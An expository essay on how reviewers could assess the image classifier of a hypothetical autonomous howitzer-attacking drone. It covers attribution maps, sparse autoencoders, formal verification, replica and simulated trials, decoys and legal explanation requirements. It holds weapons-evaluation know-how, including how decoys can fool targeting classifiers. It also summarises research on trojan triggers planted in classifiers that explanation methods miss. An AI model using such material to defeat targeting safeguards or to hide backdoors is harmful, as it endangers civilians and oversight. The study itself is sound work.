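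Engineers can test a map's faithfulness by hiding the bright parts and checking whether the classifier's score falls more than it does when they hide other parts. The result depends on the details of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that Grad-CAM did best overall when the researchers deleted the highlighted areas, but a different method did better when they counted only the most strongly highlighted regions. For scans without a lesion, the two methods got similar results even though their maps looked noticeably different.

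Even an accurate ranking of influences may not give a safety review the evidence it needs. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) compares explanation methods with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The specification requires engineers to identify the faults and errors in a chain of cause and effect, whereas SHAP produces a ranked list of features. In one example of a failure that raised no alarm, the actual cause, a brightness problem, came eighth in the list, so an engineer who investigated only the top five features would have missed it.

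### Maps of military targets

Bauer and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks, using 400 radar images of military vehicles. They measured how faithful the resulting maps were, how much the maps changed when the image changed slightly, how concise they were, and whether they differed between vehicle classes.

Whether a network's maps seemed faithful depended heavily on the method used to make them. With deconvolution, only two of the six networks seemed to have faithful maps. With a method that replaces small blocks of pixels, all six did. Bauer and colleagues found no method that was clearly best and recommend using several. They also measured how much of the bright areas fell on the vehicle or its shadow. The largest network's maps concentrated on the vehicle, while those of one smaller network did so less clearly.

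Sometimes the methods agreed. For an American cargo truck, all nine maps had a bright spot at the tip of the vehicle. That gives the reviewer something specific to check, for example by photographing the truck with that part covered. But this agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because related methods tended to produce similar maps.

Grad-CAM has exposed reliance on the background in target recognition. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites work by Heiligers and Huizing on a network that scored 97.6% on the MSTAR radar images. Their Grad-CAM maps indicated that the network relied on the surrounding ground for six of the ten vehicle types. The Fraunhofer paper's claim that its own network used only the vehicle also rested partly on Grad-CAM.

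In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the American defence company Raytheon consider a human analyst who checks targets suggested by software. The analyst may be unable to look inside some of that software because it is proprietary. The researchers suggest training a separate network to imitate the software and explaining that network instead. As a prototype, they trained a network to count aircraft engines in satellite pictures and applied Grad-CAM to it.

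Many of the maps highlighted wings, tails and engines, as one would hope, but others highlighted a single wing, or the edge of the picture with almost no aircraft in it. A similar network for counting tail fins did not seem to work correctly. Stramandinoli and colleagues present the prototype as a proof of concept and consider current explanation methods inadequate for this use.

The stand-in is a bigger problem for a weapons review than the odd maps. Like the barrel and mud networks, the stand-in and the original could agree on every test picture and still rely on different features, so a clean map from the stand-in would be weak evidence about the classifier on the drone. A reviewer should insist on access to the classifier itself, which the ministry can require in the purchase contract.

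Stramandinoli and colleagues also point out that a map is a poor explanation for someone who thinks in terms of engines and wings. It highlights pixels, and the analyst has to guess how the network used them. A bright patch on a howitzer's barrel could mean that the network responds to its length, its angle or the paint. Each map also explains only one picture. An analyst can look at a map before approving each target, but nobody will look at one when the howitzer drone attacks without a radio link.

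In *Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems*, Buhrmester, Muench and colleagues (2026) likewise emphasise the limitations of explaining automatic target recognition (ATR) software after its training, and look for more robust approaches. Researchers are still studying whether such explanations help military users at all. *From transparency to trust* (2026), the plan for a doctoral project on object detection in defence, includes an experiment on whether explanations support justified trust or encourage people to rely on the software too much.

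### Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects?

A reviewer who already suspects that the classifier relies on mud can test this with photographs of lorries in mud, without a saliency map. Explanations would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to training pictures and checked that the trained networks relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the cue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were attribution maps, measures of how much named concepts influenced the output, and lists of the training pictures that had most affected it.

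All three were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, as a blurred background is. A map may well highlight the right place, but blur has no outline, so a person who sees the background highlighted may think the network is relying on trees or sky. The maps also made some networks that did not rely on the cue look as if they did.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer when a certain trigger appears in the picture. They used triggers that people could recognise, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would show. They then tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained the triggers. A reviewer would not normally have such pictures, but even with this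 advantage the methods often failed to pick out the trigger.

Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that generate pictures from the network, as feature visualisation does. They asked whether people could identify the trojans from these pictures. Such methods have an advantage over maps because they don't need a photograph of the trigger. If a strip of orange tape made the howitzer classifier give a high score, no map would reveal this until somebody photographed orange tape.

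The planted faults differ from natural ones, so we cannot use these experiments to estimate a success rate for reviews of the howitzer drone. A trojan is a sharp rule that somebody added deliberately, while reliance on mud may be a slight tendency spread across thousands of parameters. The participants also knew there was a fault to find. An ordinary review could well be harder for both reasons.

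### Taking the network apart

Maps and generated pictures relate inputs to outputs, but an engineer can also trace the calculation in between. The engineer chooses a unit, finds which units in the previous layer affect it most strongly, and works backwards. Connected units that together do a recognisable job are called a circuit, like the one that detected cars from windows above wheels. The engineer can test this explanation by switching off the "window" unit and checking whether the response to cars weakens.

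The trouble is that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to separate them. If h is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder calculates a longer list f, from which it rebuilds the original as closely as it can:

- f = max(0, Vh + c)
- ĥ = Wf + b

Training adjusts V, W, b and c to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ∑f_j. The first term penalises differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises large values in f, so that most entries are zero for any given picture. Each entry ideally corresponds to one feature. Engineers look at the pictures for which an entry is highest, give the entry a name such as "tracks" or "wet soil", and switch it off to see how this affects the score.

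For the howitzer drone, this could be much more useful than a heatmap. If switching off "wet soil" lowered the scores of howitzers in fields by 3 points, the reviewer would have experimental evidence that the classifier relied on the soil and would know which photographs to order next.

But the rebuilt activations are never quite the same as the originals. Suppose a lorry scores 1.5, just above the drone's limit of 1.39, but scores only 1.2 when the engineers replace the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones. The part of the calculation that the autoencoder failed to capture pushed the score above the limit, so the engineers may have a name for every feature in the list and still be unable to explain the attack.

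The list of features also depends partly on the method. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) report in *Archetypal SAE* that training sparse autoencoders for vision models on similar data could produce sharply different sets of features, and they propose a more stable design. In a review, this instability would mean that one set of engineers might find "wet soil" in the classifier and another might not.

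Naming an entry after a concept can mislead too, because an entry named for wet soil may also respond to wet asphalt. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) warns that explanations in terms of concepts that people understand can change with the layer, the data and the examples chosen to represent a concept. *Position* (2026), a paper on the direction of explainability research, says that explanations of all kinds, including those from sparse autoencoders, rarely influence real work, and that people often discard them after generating them.

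### Classifiers that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can understand. According to Bauer and colleagues' summary of her argument, explanations made afterwards give summary statistics about how predictions relate to features, which do not accurately describe how the network decides. She also notes that saliency maps for correctly and wrongly classified pictures can look much the same. The reviewer might be reassured by a map that highlights a howitzer's barrel, then see a map that highlights the boom of a crane the drone had wrongly selected.

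The toy classifier that scored tracks and tube length is interpretable in this sense, because anyone who reads its one-line rule can see that it might mistake a crane for a target. Like an engineer's template, the rule applies to every input, so the reviewer can work out which civilian objects would satisfy it.

The readable rule's weakness is that it depends on measuring the tube. In practice, another learned network is likely to turn the 40,000 brightness values into "5 metres of tube", which moves the opaque part to an earlier stage without removing it. If that network measures a shadow or a telegraph pole as a tube, the rule will apply correctly to a false measurement.

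*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier radar classifiers, some of which calculated uninterpretable features from inputs that people could interpret. It proposes a design meant to make the reasoning clearer. *Position* agrees that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but notes that many modern models have no known interpretable version.

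Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, contrary to common belief. Her case is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of previous convictions, and weaker for camera images. A ministry could still ask the contractor to build an interpretable version and compare the two. If it recognised 96% of the howitzers instead of 98% but let the reviewer predict its mistakes, many reviewers would reasonably prefer it. If it recognised only 60%, the choice would be harder, although missing a howitzer does not itself endanger a civilian.

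A hybrid system could also combine the opaque classifier with a separate, readable rule. The drone would attack only if the classifier identified an object as a target and the object also satisfied the rule, for example that its hull is between 6 and 8 metres long. The rule would exclude some cranes and lorries for a reason that the reviewer could check, but it would still depend on the drone measuring the hull correctly.

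### Proofs about small changes

Formal verification provides a mathematical proof about every picture in a defined region. For an image classifier, the region usually consists of all pictures in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in a chosen photograph by at most a small amount ε. The engineer tries to prove that the classifier gives every one of these pictures the same output as the photograph.

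A tiny network with two pixels shows how this works. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network first calculates h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and then z = 10h − 4. In a photograph of a lorry, x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is 0.2, so h is 0.1 and z is −3. With ε = 0.1:

- x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h lies between 0 and 0.3.
- z lies between −4 and −1.

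Every score in this region is below 1.39, so no change of this size can make the drone attack the lorry. The proof covers infinitely many pictures, which no amount of testing could do. With ε = 0.25, x₁ can reach 0.55 and x₂ can fall to 0, so the score can reach 1.5 and the proof fails.

In a large network, the engineer must carry such ranges through many layers, and they tend to become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, the expression x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. A proof can therefore fail even when no dangerous picture exists. More exact methods treat each unit being on or off as separate cases. Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so the calculation soon becomes too large.

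The bigger limitation for a reviewer is the region the proof covers. If the drone moves slightly and the lorry shifts by one pixel, pixels along a sharp edge can change from black to white, far more than ε = 0.1 allows, even though a person would call it the same picture. Mud, snow or a view from the other side takes the picture even further outside the region. Engineers can define other regions, such as small rotations or changes in brightness, but nobody can write down an equation for "every civilian vehicle on summer farmland".

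A proof that a classifier's label will survive any small change to a picture does not show that the label is right. The classifier might mistake a tracked crane for a howitzer, and an engineer could prove that it would keep making that mistake. The reviewer should therefore ask which photographs the proofs cover and whether the classifier labelled them correctly.

Verification can also make explanations more rigorous. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) criticises attribution maps as often unstable and merely correlational. It proposes certifying that small changes to selected features cannot move the classifier's output to one chosen class. For a picture of a tractor, the obvious choice would be "howitzer". This is a firmer claim than an attribution map offers, but it covers only changes around one picture.

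These proofs are best suited to deliberate interference and sensor noise, where small changes are the worry. They could show that a few faint marks on a lorry won't make the drone attack it, but they are much less suited to the unfamiliar crane.

### Proofs of performance

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to guarantee overall accuracy, which is closer to what a reviewer wants. They trained small transformers, a type of network, to pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower limits on how often the networks would be right.

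The simplest proof is to try every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, which a computer can manage. It can't try every picture the drone's camera could take. If each of the camera's 40,000 pixels has 256 possible values, the number of possible pictures has more than 96,000 digits.

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about its behaviour. For example, if researchers can show that a network finds the largest number in a list by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying the one with the most weight, they can check those two steps instead of every possible list. Where their account is incomplete, they have to assume the worst about the rest, which weakens the guarantee.

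Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account led to a tighter guarantee. Proof length and the strength of the guarantee are therefore useful measures of an explanation, because making it more persuasive does not improve either one. But small unexplained errors accumulated as they worked through the network, which they regard as a key obstacle.

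For the howitzer drone, the proof would also need an exact definition of the inputs. That definition could be "all lists of four numbers" or a set of 10,000 photographs, but with the photographs it would be easier to run the classifier on all of them. A useful guarantee would have to cover photographs that nobody has taken, which requires a mathematical model of farmland, vehicles, weather and the camera. If the model left out cranes, a valid proof would not rule out the classifier mistaking an occupied crane for a howitzer.

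| Method | What the claim covers | How strong the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One picture and one network | Weak until somebody changes the highlighted part and measures the effect |
| Circuits and sparse autoencoders | The parts of the network that engineers have traced | Good where switching a feature off has the predicted effect, none for the rest |
| Classifier built to be interpretable | Every input, once something has measured the features | Strong for the rule, but dependent on the measurements |
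| Formal verification | Every picture in a small region around a chosen one | Proof that the output stays the same, not that it is correct |
| Proof from a mechanistic account | Every input in an exactly defined set | Proof of a minimum accuracy, demonstrated by Gross and colleagues on a simple task |

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Partial explanations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A reviewer can show that the drone sometimes attacks because of mud by finding one lorry that it selects in mud and ignores on a clean road. But an explanation that covers only part of the network or a few pictures cannot show that the drone never selects a civilian vehicle for an irrelevant reason, because that would mean excluding every such reason, including those nobody has imagined.

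A map that highlights the road does not, however, establish that the classifier has a fault. Suppose low sun adds glare G to the whole picture. The area around the barrel then has brightness B + G, and an empty patch of road has brightness G. A classifier with the score z = 10[(B + G) − G] − 5 subtracts the road's brightness to cancel the glare. A map would correctly mark the road as very influential, but the classifier uses the road to correct its measurement of the barrel. Forcing the network to ignore the road would make the drone less accurate. *Feature salience* calls the belief that models use only informative features a widespread misunderstanding.

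So engineers should test a suspicious map with an experiment, as they would a suspicious visualisation. If they replace the mud under the same lorry with grass and the drone stops selecting it, the fault is real, even if the map was unreliable.

A search that finds no fault is still useful evidence if it would probably have found one. Suppose 30 of every 100 classifiers submitted for review rely on a dangerous shortcut, and a method detects half of those and never flags a sound classifier. It clears 85 classifiers, of which 15 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 18%. The chance would fall to about 4% if the method detected nine in ten faults, but only to about 28% if it detected one in ten.

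False positives make both flags and clearances less reliable. If the method that detects half of the faults also flags 14 of the 70 sound classifiers, only 15 of the 29 it flags are faulty. The share of faulty classifiers among those it clears rises to about 21%.

A reviewer should therefore request the detection rate with any clean explanation. The contractor could measure it with the experiment suggested for visualisations, in which people try to identify which howitzer classifiers have planted shortcuts. The rate would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, because analysts who can spot nine out of ten classifiers that rely on mud may still miss every one that relies on camera noise.

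Removing a known fault may also leave others in place. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* reports an experiment on a newer collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings. On images kept out of training, a network scored 96.8% in the surroundings it had trained in and 22.8% in new ones. When shown only the background, it scored 75.6% in the old surroundings and 6.9% in the new, so it had been using the background as a shortcut. Training and testing the network on images with the background blacked out raised its score in the new surroundings to 30.8%, still far below its 94.7% in the old ones.

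## Can tests against physical replicas replace an explanation?

A reviewer who cannot explain the howitzer drone's classifier could still have the developers test it on more targets and in more places. An army rarely owns many enemy howitzers and can't run trials on a future battlefield, but developers can use replicas, which are physical facsimiles used in tests. A replica target copies the object that the weapon should recognise, such as a full-size howitzer built from plywood and steel tube. A replica environment copies the place where the weapon will operate, such as a stretch of farmland with barns, ditches and parked tractors. A trial can use one without the other, so the reviewer should ask which parts were copies.

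### Copying the surroundings

Hughes expects reviewers to need evidence of how a weapon recognises targets and non-targets in many situations, and thinks "physical facsimiles of the intended operating environments" could take a lot of money and time. A mock village built for the howitzer drone's summer trials would need snow for the winter trials, and the machinery on a mock building site would need changing every few days.

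Hughes suggests computer simulation as an alternative. The computer generates pictures of the village, the weather and the vehicles and passes them to the classifier. It can repeat this thousands of times with different details, and the reviewer can compare the resulting error rate with a required standard. The reviewer might also need to evaluate the simulator, and Hughes thinks existing reviews are broad enough to include this.

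The simulator needs its own review because running it more times does not correct its errors. Suppose it draws tracked cranes so crudely that the classifier mistakes 1 in 1,000 simulated cranes for howitzers, when it would mistake 1 in 100 real ones. A million runs would leave almost no statistical uncertainty about the simulated error rate, but that rate would still be a tenth of the real one.

Radar researchers have measured how much small choices in a simulator can matter. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), a study partly funded by the French defence ministry, Camus, Monteux and colleagues trained networks only on simulated radar images and tested them on 3,203 real ones from the MSTAR collection. Their simulator, Salsa, calculates how radar waves bounce off a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle. Some of the waves also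 bounce off the ground, so the soil beneath a vehicle affects its image. The researchers changed only the simulated ground and kept the vehicles and viewing angles the same.

| Simulated ground in the training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |

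The error rate ranged from about 22% to under 14% depending on the choice of ground, which had nothing to do with the shape of the vehicles. The researchers could tell which ground worked best only because they had real images for comparison. As far as they know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, so rough bare soil may have done well because it resembled that field.

Camus and colleagues also tested their networks on simulated images, which is closer to what a reviewer would do. They altered these images to mislead the networks, imitating the gap between simulation and reality. Networks trained on nine kinds of rough ground still averaged 93.6% on the simulated images, compared with about 87% on real ones. A reviewer who had seen only the simulated test would have expected about half as many errors as the networks made on real images.

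These networks had an advantage in the simulated test because they had learned from images made by the same simulator. The howitzer drone learned from photographs, so a simulated test might make it look worse than it is. The reviewer should find out whether the contractor used one simulator for both training and testing. The engineers should also recreate some scenes they have photographed in the simulator and check that the classifier gives the simulated and real versions similar scores. This comparison requires at least a few physical trials, so simulation cannot fully replace them.

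### A trial with a copied howitzer

Suppose the ministry has one captured howitzer and enough money to build ten full-size replicas. A trial could go as follows:

1. The reviewer and the forces agree on the operating conditions, for example farmland and village edges from April to October, seen from between 100 and 500 metres up.
2. Engineers scan the captured howitzer and build the replicas from the scan. They vary the paint, the angle of the barrel and the equipment that crews strap to the outside.
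3. They photograph the howitzer and the replicas side by side with the drone's own camera. Paint that matches to the human eye may not match in a camera that also picks up infrared light.
4. They fly the drone, without its warhead, over replicas and civilian vehicles in many different scenes, and record every score.
5. In some of the scenes they swap a replica for the captured howitzer, leave everything else alone, and fly the drone again.

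Moving one heavy gun from scene to scene is slow, so a contractor in a hurry may want to skip the swap. Without the swap, the trial measures only how well the drone recognises replicas.

Smaller replicas would be cheaper, but the sensor would have to change too. A radar echo depends on an object's size relative to the wavelength, so a one-tenth scale model needs a radar with one-tenth of the wavelength, say 3 millimetres instead of 3 centimetres. This works fairly well for bare metal but less well for wet soil, which responds differently at different wavelengths, and the French results suggest that the ground matters. For a camera, a one-tenth scale howitzer at one-tenth of the distance fills the same part of the picture, but the grass beside it looks ten times too tall. Scale models may still be worth measuring where nothing better exists. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with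 Multiple Poses for ATR*, for instance, reports a lack of public radar data for evaluating recognition methods.

### Which features must the copy match?

Engineers know what to copy when they build replicas to test simpler sensors. A metal detector responds to metal, so a replica landmine needs the right metal parts at the right depth, and its colour doesn't matter. To test ground-penetrating radar, engineers would also have to match how the casing and filling affect radio waves.

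Nobody has such a list for the howitzer drone. A replica is a fair stand-in only if it matches the howitzer in the features the classifier uses, and those are exactly what the reviewer does not know. Suppose one classifier relies mainly on a vehicle's outline (O) and another mainly on its surface texture (T), each measured from 0 to 1:

- Outline classifier: z = 6O + 2T − 4
- Texture classifier: z = 2O + 6T − 4

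A real howitzer has O = 1 and T = 1, so it scores 4 with both classifiers. A plastic replica with a perfect outline but only a fifth of the right texture scores 2.4 with the outline classifier and −0.8 with the texture classifier. A drone with either classifier attacks anything that scores above 1.39. The replica would therefore be a usable stand-in for testing the drone with the outline classifier, but it would make the drone with the texture classifier appear unable to recognise howitzers.

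Even a detailed copy of a target can differ from the real one in ways that affect a classifier. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE dataset pairs real MSTAR images with simulated images of the same vehicles. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, its makers adjusted their computer models to match photographs and records of the individual vehicles, down to small hatches. When they inspected a random selection of pairs, the vehicles matched in position, orientation and brightness. Yet a network trained only on the simulated images suffered a "dramatic performance hit" on the real ones, whereas networks trained and tested on real images were nearly perfect. The models had no dents, dirt or manufacturing variations, and the simulated ground had no rocks or plants.

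The experiment ran in the opposite direction from a weapons review, where the classifier would learn from real pictures and be tested on copies. It still shows that a careful copy can differ from the original in ways that affect a network's output. A physical replica's main advantage over a simulated one is that it has real soil, plants and light around it. But a plywood howitzer weighs far less than a steel one, so it won't sink into soft ground or leave deep tracks. If the classifier has learned to rely on those tracks, the drone may attack the real gun but not the replica.

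People are also poor judges of whether a copy is close enough. When Camus and colleagues reduced Salsa's sampling of each vehicle's surface from one simulated ray per square centimetre to one per 10 square centimetres, they could see only minor differences in the images. But networks trained on the coarser images classified 81.5% of real images correctly, compared with 85% for networks trained on the finer ones.

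Comparing the classifier's internal activations may be a better test of the replicas. The makers of SAMPLE trained a network on real images, removed its last layer, and compared the activations that real and simulated images produced. For most vehicles, the two sets of activations formed neighbouring groups that did not fully overlap. Engineers could make the same comparison with the drone's classifier, using photographs of the captured howitzer and the replicas. If the activations were almost identical, the replicas would match the howitzer in whatever features the classifier was using in those photographs, and nobody would have to identify them. This is the most promising way to test replicas when the features are unknown, though it requires access to the classifier and a real howitzer to photograph.

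### Agreement without an explanation

Someone who favours replica tests could argue that even this is unnecessary. If the drone gives the same answer for the replica and the real howitzer in scene after scene, it hardly matters why. The argument is good because it replaces a question about how the classifier works inside with one engineers can answer by experiment.

Suppose the drone recognises a replica in a share R of scenes, and its answers for the replica and the real howitzer differ in a share d. Its recognition rate for the real howitzer must then lie between R − d and R + d. If the engineers run 300 independent pairs of trials and find no disagreement, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on d at about 1%. If the drone also recognises 98% of replicas in thousands of replica-only trials drawn from the same conditions, they can reasonably conclude that it would recognise at least about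 97% of real howitzers in those conditions. A few hundred trials with the captured howitzer would thus let the engineers use thousands of cheaper replica trials to estimate how often the drone recognises the real weapon.

The engineers have to compare the answers pair by pair, because equal totals can hide disagreement. Suppose the 300 pairs came out like this:

| | Replica recognised | Replica missed |
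|---|---|---|
| Howitzer recognised | 276 | 12 |
| Howitzer missed | 12 | 0 |

The drone recognised the howitzer and the replica in 288 of 300 scenes each, or 96%. But it never missed both in the same scene, so its answers differed in 24 scenes, including the 12 where it missed the howitzer. A summary that reported only "96% on both" would conceal that these replicas are useless for finding out when the drone fails.

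Paired trials are much less helpful for rare false alarms. Suppose the forces will accept no more than 1 false alarm per 10,000 tracked cranes. To bound the rate for real cranes, the engineers would have to add d to the rate for replicas, so d would have to be below 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 pairs, each including a real crane, and by then they could use the results for the real cranes alone. Comparing scores would take fewer trials. If the scores for real and replica cranes never differed by more than 0.5, and every replica scored below −2, real cranes would seem to score well below the attack threshold of 1.39. But that inference assumes that unusual scenes behave like the ones in the trial, and rare false alarms may well come from unusual scenes.

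The agreement also holds only for the conditions that the engineers sampled. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks on SAMPLE's simulated images alone and tested them on its real ones. According to Camus and colleagues, several combinations of techniques reached almost 95% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable scenario. SAMPLE itself makes the task easier. It shows the vehicles only from directions between 10 and 80 degrees, rather than from all around. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), SAMPLE's makers also shifted the real images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated version, which requires having both images.

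The Salsa result is probably a better guide to what a ministry could achieve without access to the enemy's vehicles. Camus and colleagues used one ready-made computer model from the internet for each type of vehicle, gave it generic materials, and did not tune it to the real images. Their network still scored 87% across the full circle of viewing directions, which is respectable for a network trained without real radar images, but far below the near-perfect scores of networks trained with them.

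For the howitzer drone, 300 matching pairs over July farmland would not show that the replicas also match in December, when snow settles differently on cold steel than on plywood. The trial also used only one captured howitzer, so it did not test whether the replicas match other guns of the same type with extra boxes or a different camouflage net.

### The submunition detector

*Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, by Harvey and LeBrun, describes a detector that its developers tested on both replicas and real objects. It finds the 9N235 submunition, a small finned bomb that rockets scatter over a wide area and that often fails to explode. It also finds the 9N210, which looks almost the same. Harvey's project VFRAME built the detector with Tech 4 Tracing, a non-profit group of arms-control and technology specialists, to help investigators search photographs and videos from the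 war in Ukraine. They plan a version for drones that survey the ground.

Too few varied photographs were available online to train a detector, so in spring 2022 the team visited a military bomb-disposal centre in Europe and took about 200 photographs of a submunition with its explosive removed, turning it on a motorised table. Photogrammetry software, which works out an object's shape from overlapping photographs, produced a computer model accurate to less than a millimetre. The team used the model to generate more than 10,000 artificial pictures with varied lighting, dirt, damage and camera lenses. They also 3D-printed full-size plastic replicas, finished them by hand to look real, and photographed them outdoors.

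The test set contained 2,099 examples of the submunition:

| Source of the picture | Examples |
|---|---|
| Replicas only | 606 |
| Replicas and real submunitions together | 722 |
| Real submunitions, explosive removed | 727 |
| Social media | 44 |

The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099 submunitions, or 98.9%, and raised 63 false alarms, so about 97% of the objects it marked were submunitions. This is better evidence than a test on replicas alone, because more than a third of the examples came from pictures with no replicas.

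Harvey and LeBrun do not give separate results for each row, which a reader would need to judge the replicas. If all 23 misses were among the 44 examples from social media, the overall figure would be the same, but the detector would have found fewer than half of those examples. That is unlikely, and the article shows some successful detections in such pictures, but it is consistent with the total. The social media pictures also most resemble the ones an investigator would search. The reviewer of the howitzer drone should insist on separate scores for replicas and real howitzers, as well as the paired results.

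The two developers acknowledge that their scores depend entirely on the quality of a test set that outsiders cannot inspect, and they want an independent committee to oversee certified test sets. They also say that a detector trained on computer-generated pictures will always give overconfident and misleading results if the test pictures are computer-generated too. Photographing a plastic replica in a real forest avoids this problem, because the light, the mud and the camera are all real.

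A replica can introduce artefacts of its own, however. Harvey and LeBrun describe using printed replicas both to train the network and to test it. If a network sees the same plastic or paint in training and in testing, it may learn to recognise that material instead of the object. The team built one scene that partly checks for this, with similar-looking objects made of the same material placed among the replicas. The detector marked the replicas and ignored the other objects, so the material alone did not trigger it there. For the howitzer drone, the engineers could build a few sheds and trailers from the same plywood and paint as the replica guns. If the drone selected the sheds, its high score on the replicas would be very weak evidence that it can recognise howitzers.

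A false alarm also does much less harm in this work than in an attack. An investigator who sees that the software has marked a drainpipe moves on to the next picture, but nobody has a chance to check when the howitzer drone selects a tractor. Harvey and LeBrun even suggest lowering the threshold when surveying the site of an attack, so that people can zoom in on anything that slightly resembles the submunition.

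### When the drone accepts a decoy

If the drone recognises a plywood howitzer as readily as a steel one, the engineers have a good replica for their trials, but the same result shows that an enemy could use plywood decoys to make the drone attack the wrong thing. The ministry would like the classifier to accept replicas during the review and reject them in war, but no classifier with fixed parameters can do both with the same replica in the same scene.

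A drone that attacks a decoy in an empty field is wasted, which is more a military problem than a legal one. The legal risk arises because the enemy chooses where to put the decoys. If one is beside a farmhouse, the drone may explode there, and the commander who launched it may never know that there was nothing of military value to weigh against the harm to the family inside. Civilians also make things that look like guns, including film props, museum models and playground equipment. If a drone mistakes the ministry's plywood howitzer for a real one, the reviewer has reason to worry that it would attack those objects too.

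The developers could retrain the classifier to reject decoys, for example by adding a heat sensor so that it can check for a warm engine. But they would then have to repeat the trials with heated replicas, and the enemy could put heaters in its decoys too. Each improvement against decoys also makes convincing replicas more expensive to build. The retrained classifier might also miss a real howitzer parked overnight with its engine off, although that mistake does not endanger civilians.

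Replicas that the drone only sometimes recognises as targets may be the most useful to a reviewer. Engineers can take the barrel off a replica, put the barrel on a lorry, or swap the tracks for wheels, and see how each change affects whether the drone attacks. If it attacks no replica without a barrel but does attack a lorry with one, the tests help to explain the classifier, because they reveal something about the features it uses that a perfect copy would not.

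Public radar research provides little evidence about how classifiers handle decoys. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that the MSTAR dataset includes a decoy object, but the vast majority of studies leave it out. Without the decoy, a classifier can score 100% without ever having to reject an object as none of the types it was trained to recognise.

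### Cranes, tractors and other machines

A trial with replica howitzers has the same gap, because it measures how often the drone recognises a howitzer, while distinction depends on how often it selects something else. Ten thousand perfect replicas would let the ministry measure the detection rate to a fraction of a percent, but wouldn't show how often the drone selects objects like the tracked crane, which the toy classifier scored higher than any howitzer.

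Radar engineers call such objects "out-of-library confusers", meaning objects of a type the classifier hasn't learned but may mistake for one it has. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio write in the abstract of *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* that recognition software has to withstand them. They added the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE and designed experiments to encourage qualities beyond accuracy. This is useful, but a collection made to test the recognition of military vehicles won't include most of the objects found in a farmyard.

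The ministry can hire real civilian machines, so the reviewer does not need replicas of them. A tracked crane or a combine harvester is much easier to get than an enemy howitzer, so there is little excuse for a trial with ten replica guns and no cranes. The difficulty is again the number of combinations. 40 kinds of machine, each with 5 positions of its moving parts, seen from 8 directions in 4 seasons, already make 6,400.

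Simulation suits this task better than plywood replicas do. Salsa produced 21,600 radar images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. A comparable simulator for the drone's camera could render thousands of cranes, tractors and drilling rigs in every position, and the engineers could pick those with the highest scores. They would then hire the real machines, set them up in the same positions and photograph them with the drone's camera. If the simulator had exaggerated a crane's resemblance to a howitzer, the ministry would have wasted a day's hire. A crane that the simulator rendered badly might score too low to be picked, so the engineers should also hire some machines chosen at random.

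## Does the law require an explanation if the tests are good enough?

Suppose the ministry has tested the howitzer drone about as well as anyone could. It has flown the drone over captured howitzers, replicas, cranes and tractors in all the conditions the drone will operate in, and the drone has very rarely selected the wrong object. The engineers still can't explain how the classifier distinguishes howitzers from other objects. No treaty explicitly requires a reviewer to be able to explain how a weapon selects its targets, so a lawyer who wants to refuse approval for lack of an explanation has to derive that requirement from other rules.

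### Hughes's condition

Hughes concluded in his 2019 chapter that forces should not use deep learning to recognise targets in fully autonomous weapons unless the software can grasp the context of a decision and people can explain it. His argument comes to this:

1. Reviewers, commanders and operators have legal duties that they can fulfil only if they understand how a weapon chooses its targets.
2. It is nearly impossible to understand how software built by deep learning makes its choices.
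3. People therefore cannot properly fulfil their duties if such software chooses targets without them.

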